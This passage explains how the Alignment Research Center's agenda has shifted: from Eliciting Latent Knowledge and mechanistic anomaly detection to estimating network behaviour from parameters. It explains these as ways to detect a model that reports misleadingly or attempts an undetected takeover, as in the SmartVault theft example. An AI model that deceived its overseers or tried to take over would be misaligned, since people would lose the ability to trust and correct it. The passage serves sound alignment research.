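AISafety.info's answer on ARC's agenda describes this approach accurately, including the comparison with a "normal reason". *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), a paper that tests the idea on language models, cites Christiano's post but describes the goal as flagging behaviours that "deviate from the expected patterns". A reader could easily take this to mean odd outputs. In Christiano's example, the output is an ordinary picture of a diamond, and only the way the model produced it is odd.

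The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later changed its emphasis again. In 2024, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* said that ARC was no longer pursuing most of the approaches in the report but still treated ELK as one of two central problems. It defined ELK as training an AI to report its internal beliefs honestly instead of reporting what it predicts a human would think. An AI that reports such predictions resembles the earlier bad reporter, which used the predictor's own model of people. Reference pages that describe ELK in terms of honesty may be following ARC's later wording.

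By 2026, anomaly detection was no longer central to the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) work. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's personal account published by ARC, called it "optional" and "mostly on the back burner". The researcher wrote that nobody had turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he couldn't begin to say how it would work.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now works mainly on estimating how a neural network will behave by analysing its parameters. It aims to do this at least as accurately as testers could by running the network on random inputs. If a model fails catastrophically on one input in a billion, testers who try a million inputs have about a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. An estimate based on the model's internal workings might still reveal the risk, and engineers could then train the model to reduce it. One ARC researcher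 wrote that in 2025 the center was making conceptual and theoretical progress faster than at any time since 2022.

Christiano gave ARC's latest position in *Returning to ARC* (2026). ARC plans to find mechanistic explanations of how a network behaves in training, use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and build a better training objective from those predictions. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. The 50% in the report was the chance that a worst-case solution to ELK is possible at all, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

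In the comments, Christiano explained that such a system would never report that a model is "trying" to take over. But people could ask how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated, and the estimate should jump when a takeover attempt begins. He acknowledged an exception for a takeover that people wouldn't notice even if they did investigate. To handle that case, ARC would still have to work out how to refer to the causes of what people observe, not just the observations.

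That exception is the undetectable theft from the SmartVault. ARC has postponed this part of ELK because, Christiano says, finding explanations at all is probably the main bottleneck.

The report's definition of the problem is therefore still current, and in June 2026 the Alignment Research Center's home page still referred readers to the report for ARC's broader agenda and methods. Pages that describe what ARC is doing have become outdated faster, though the reference page *Heuristic explanations* is up to date. It describes the attempt to match random sampling, gives anomaly detection as one possible use of the results, and lists ELK under "See Also". AISafety.info's answer about how ARC is trying to solve ELK, however, mentions neither anomaly detection nor the work on estimation.
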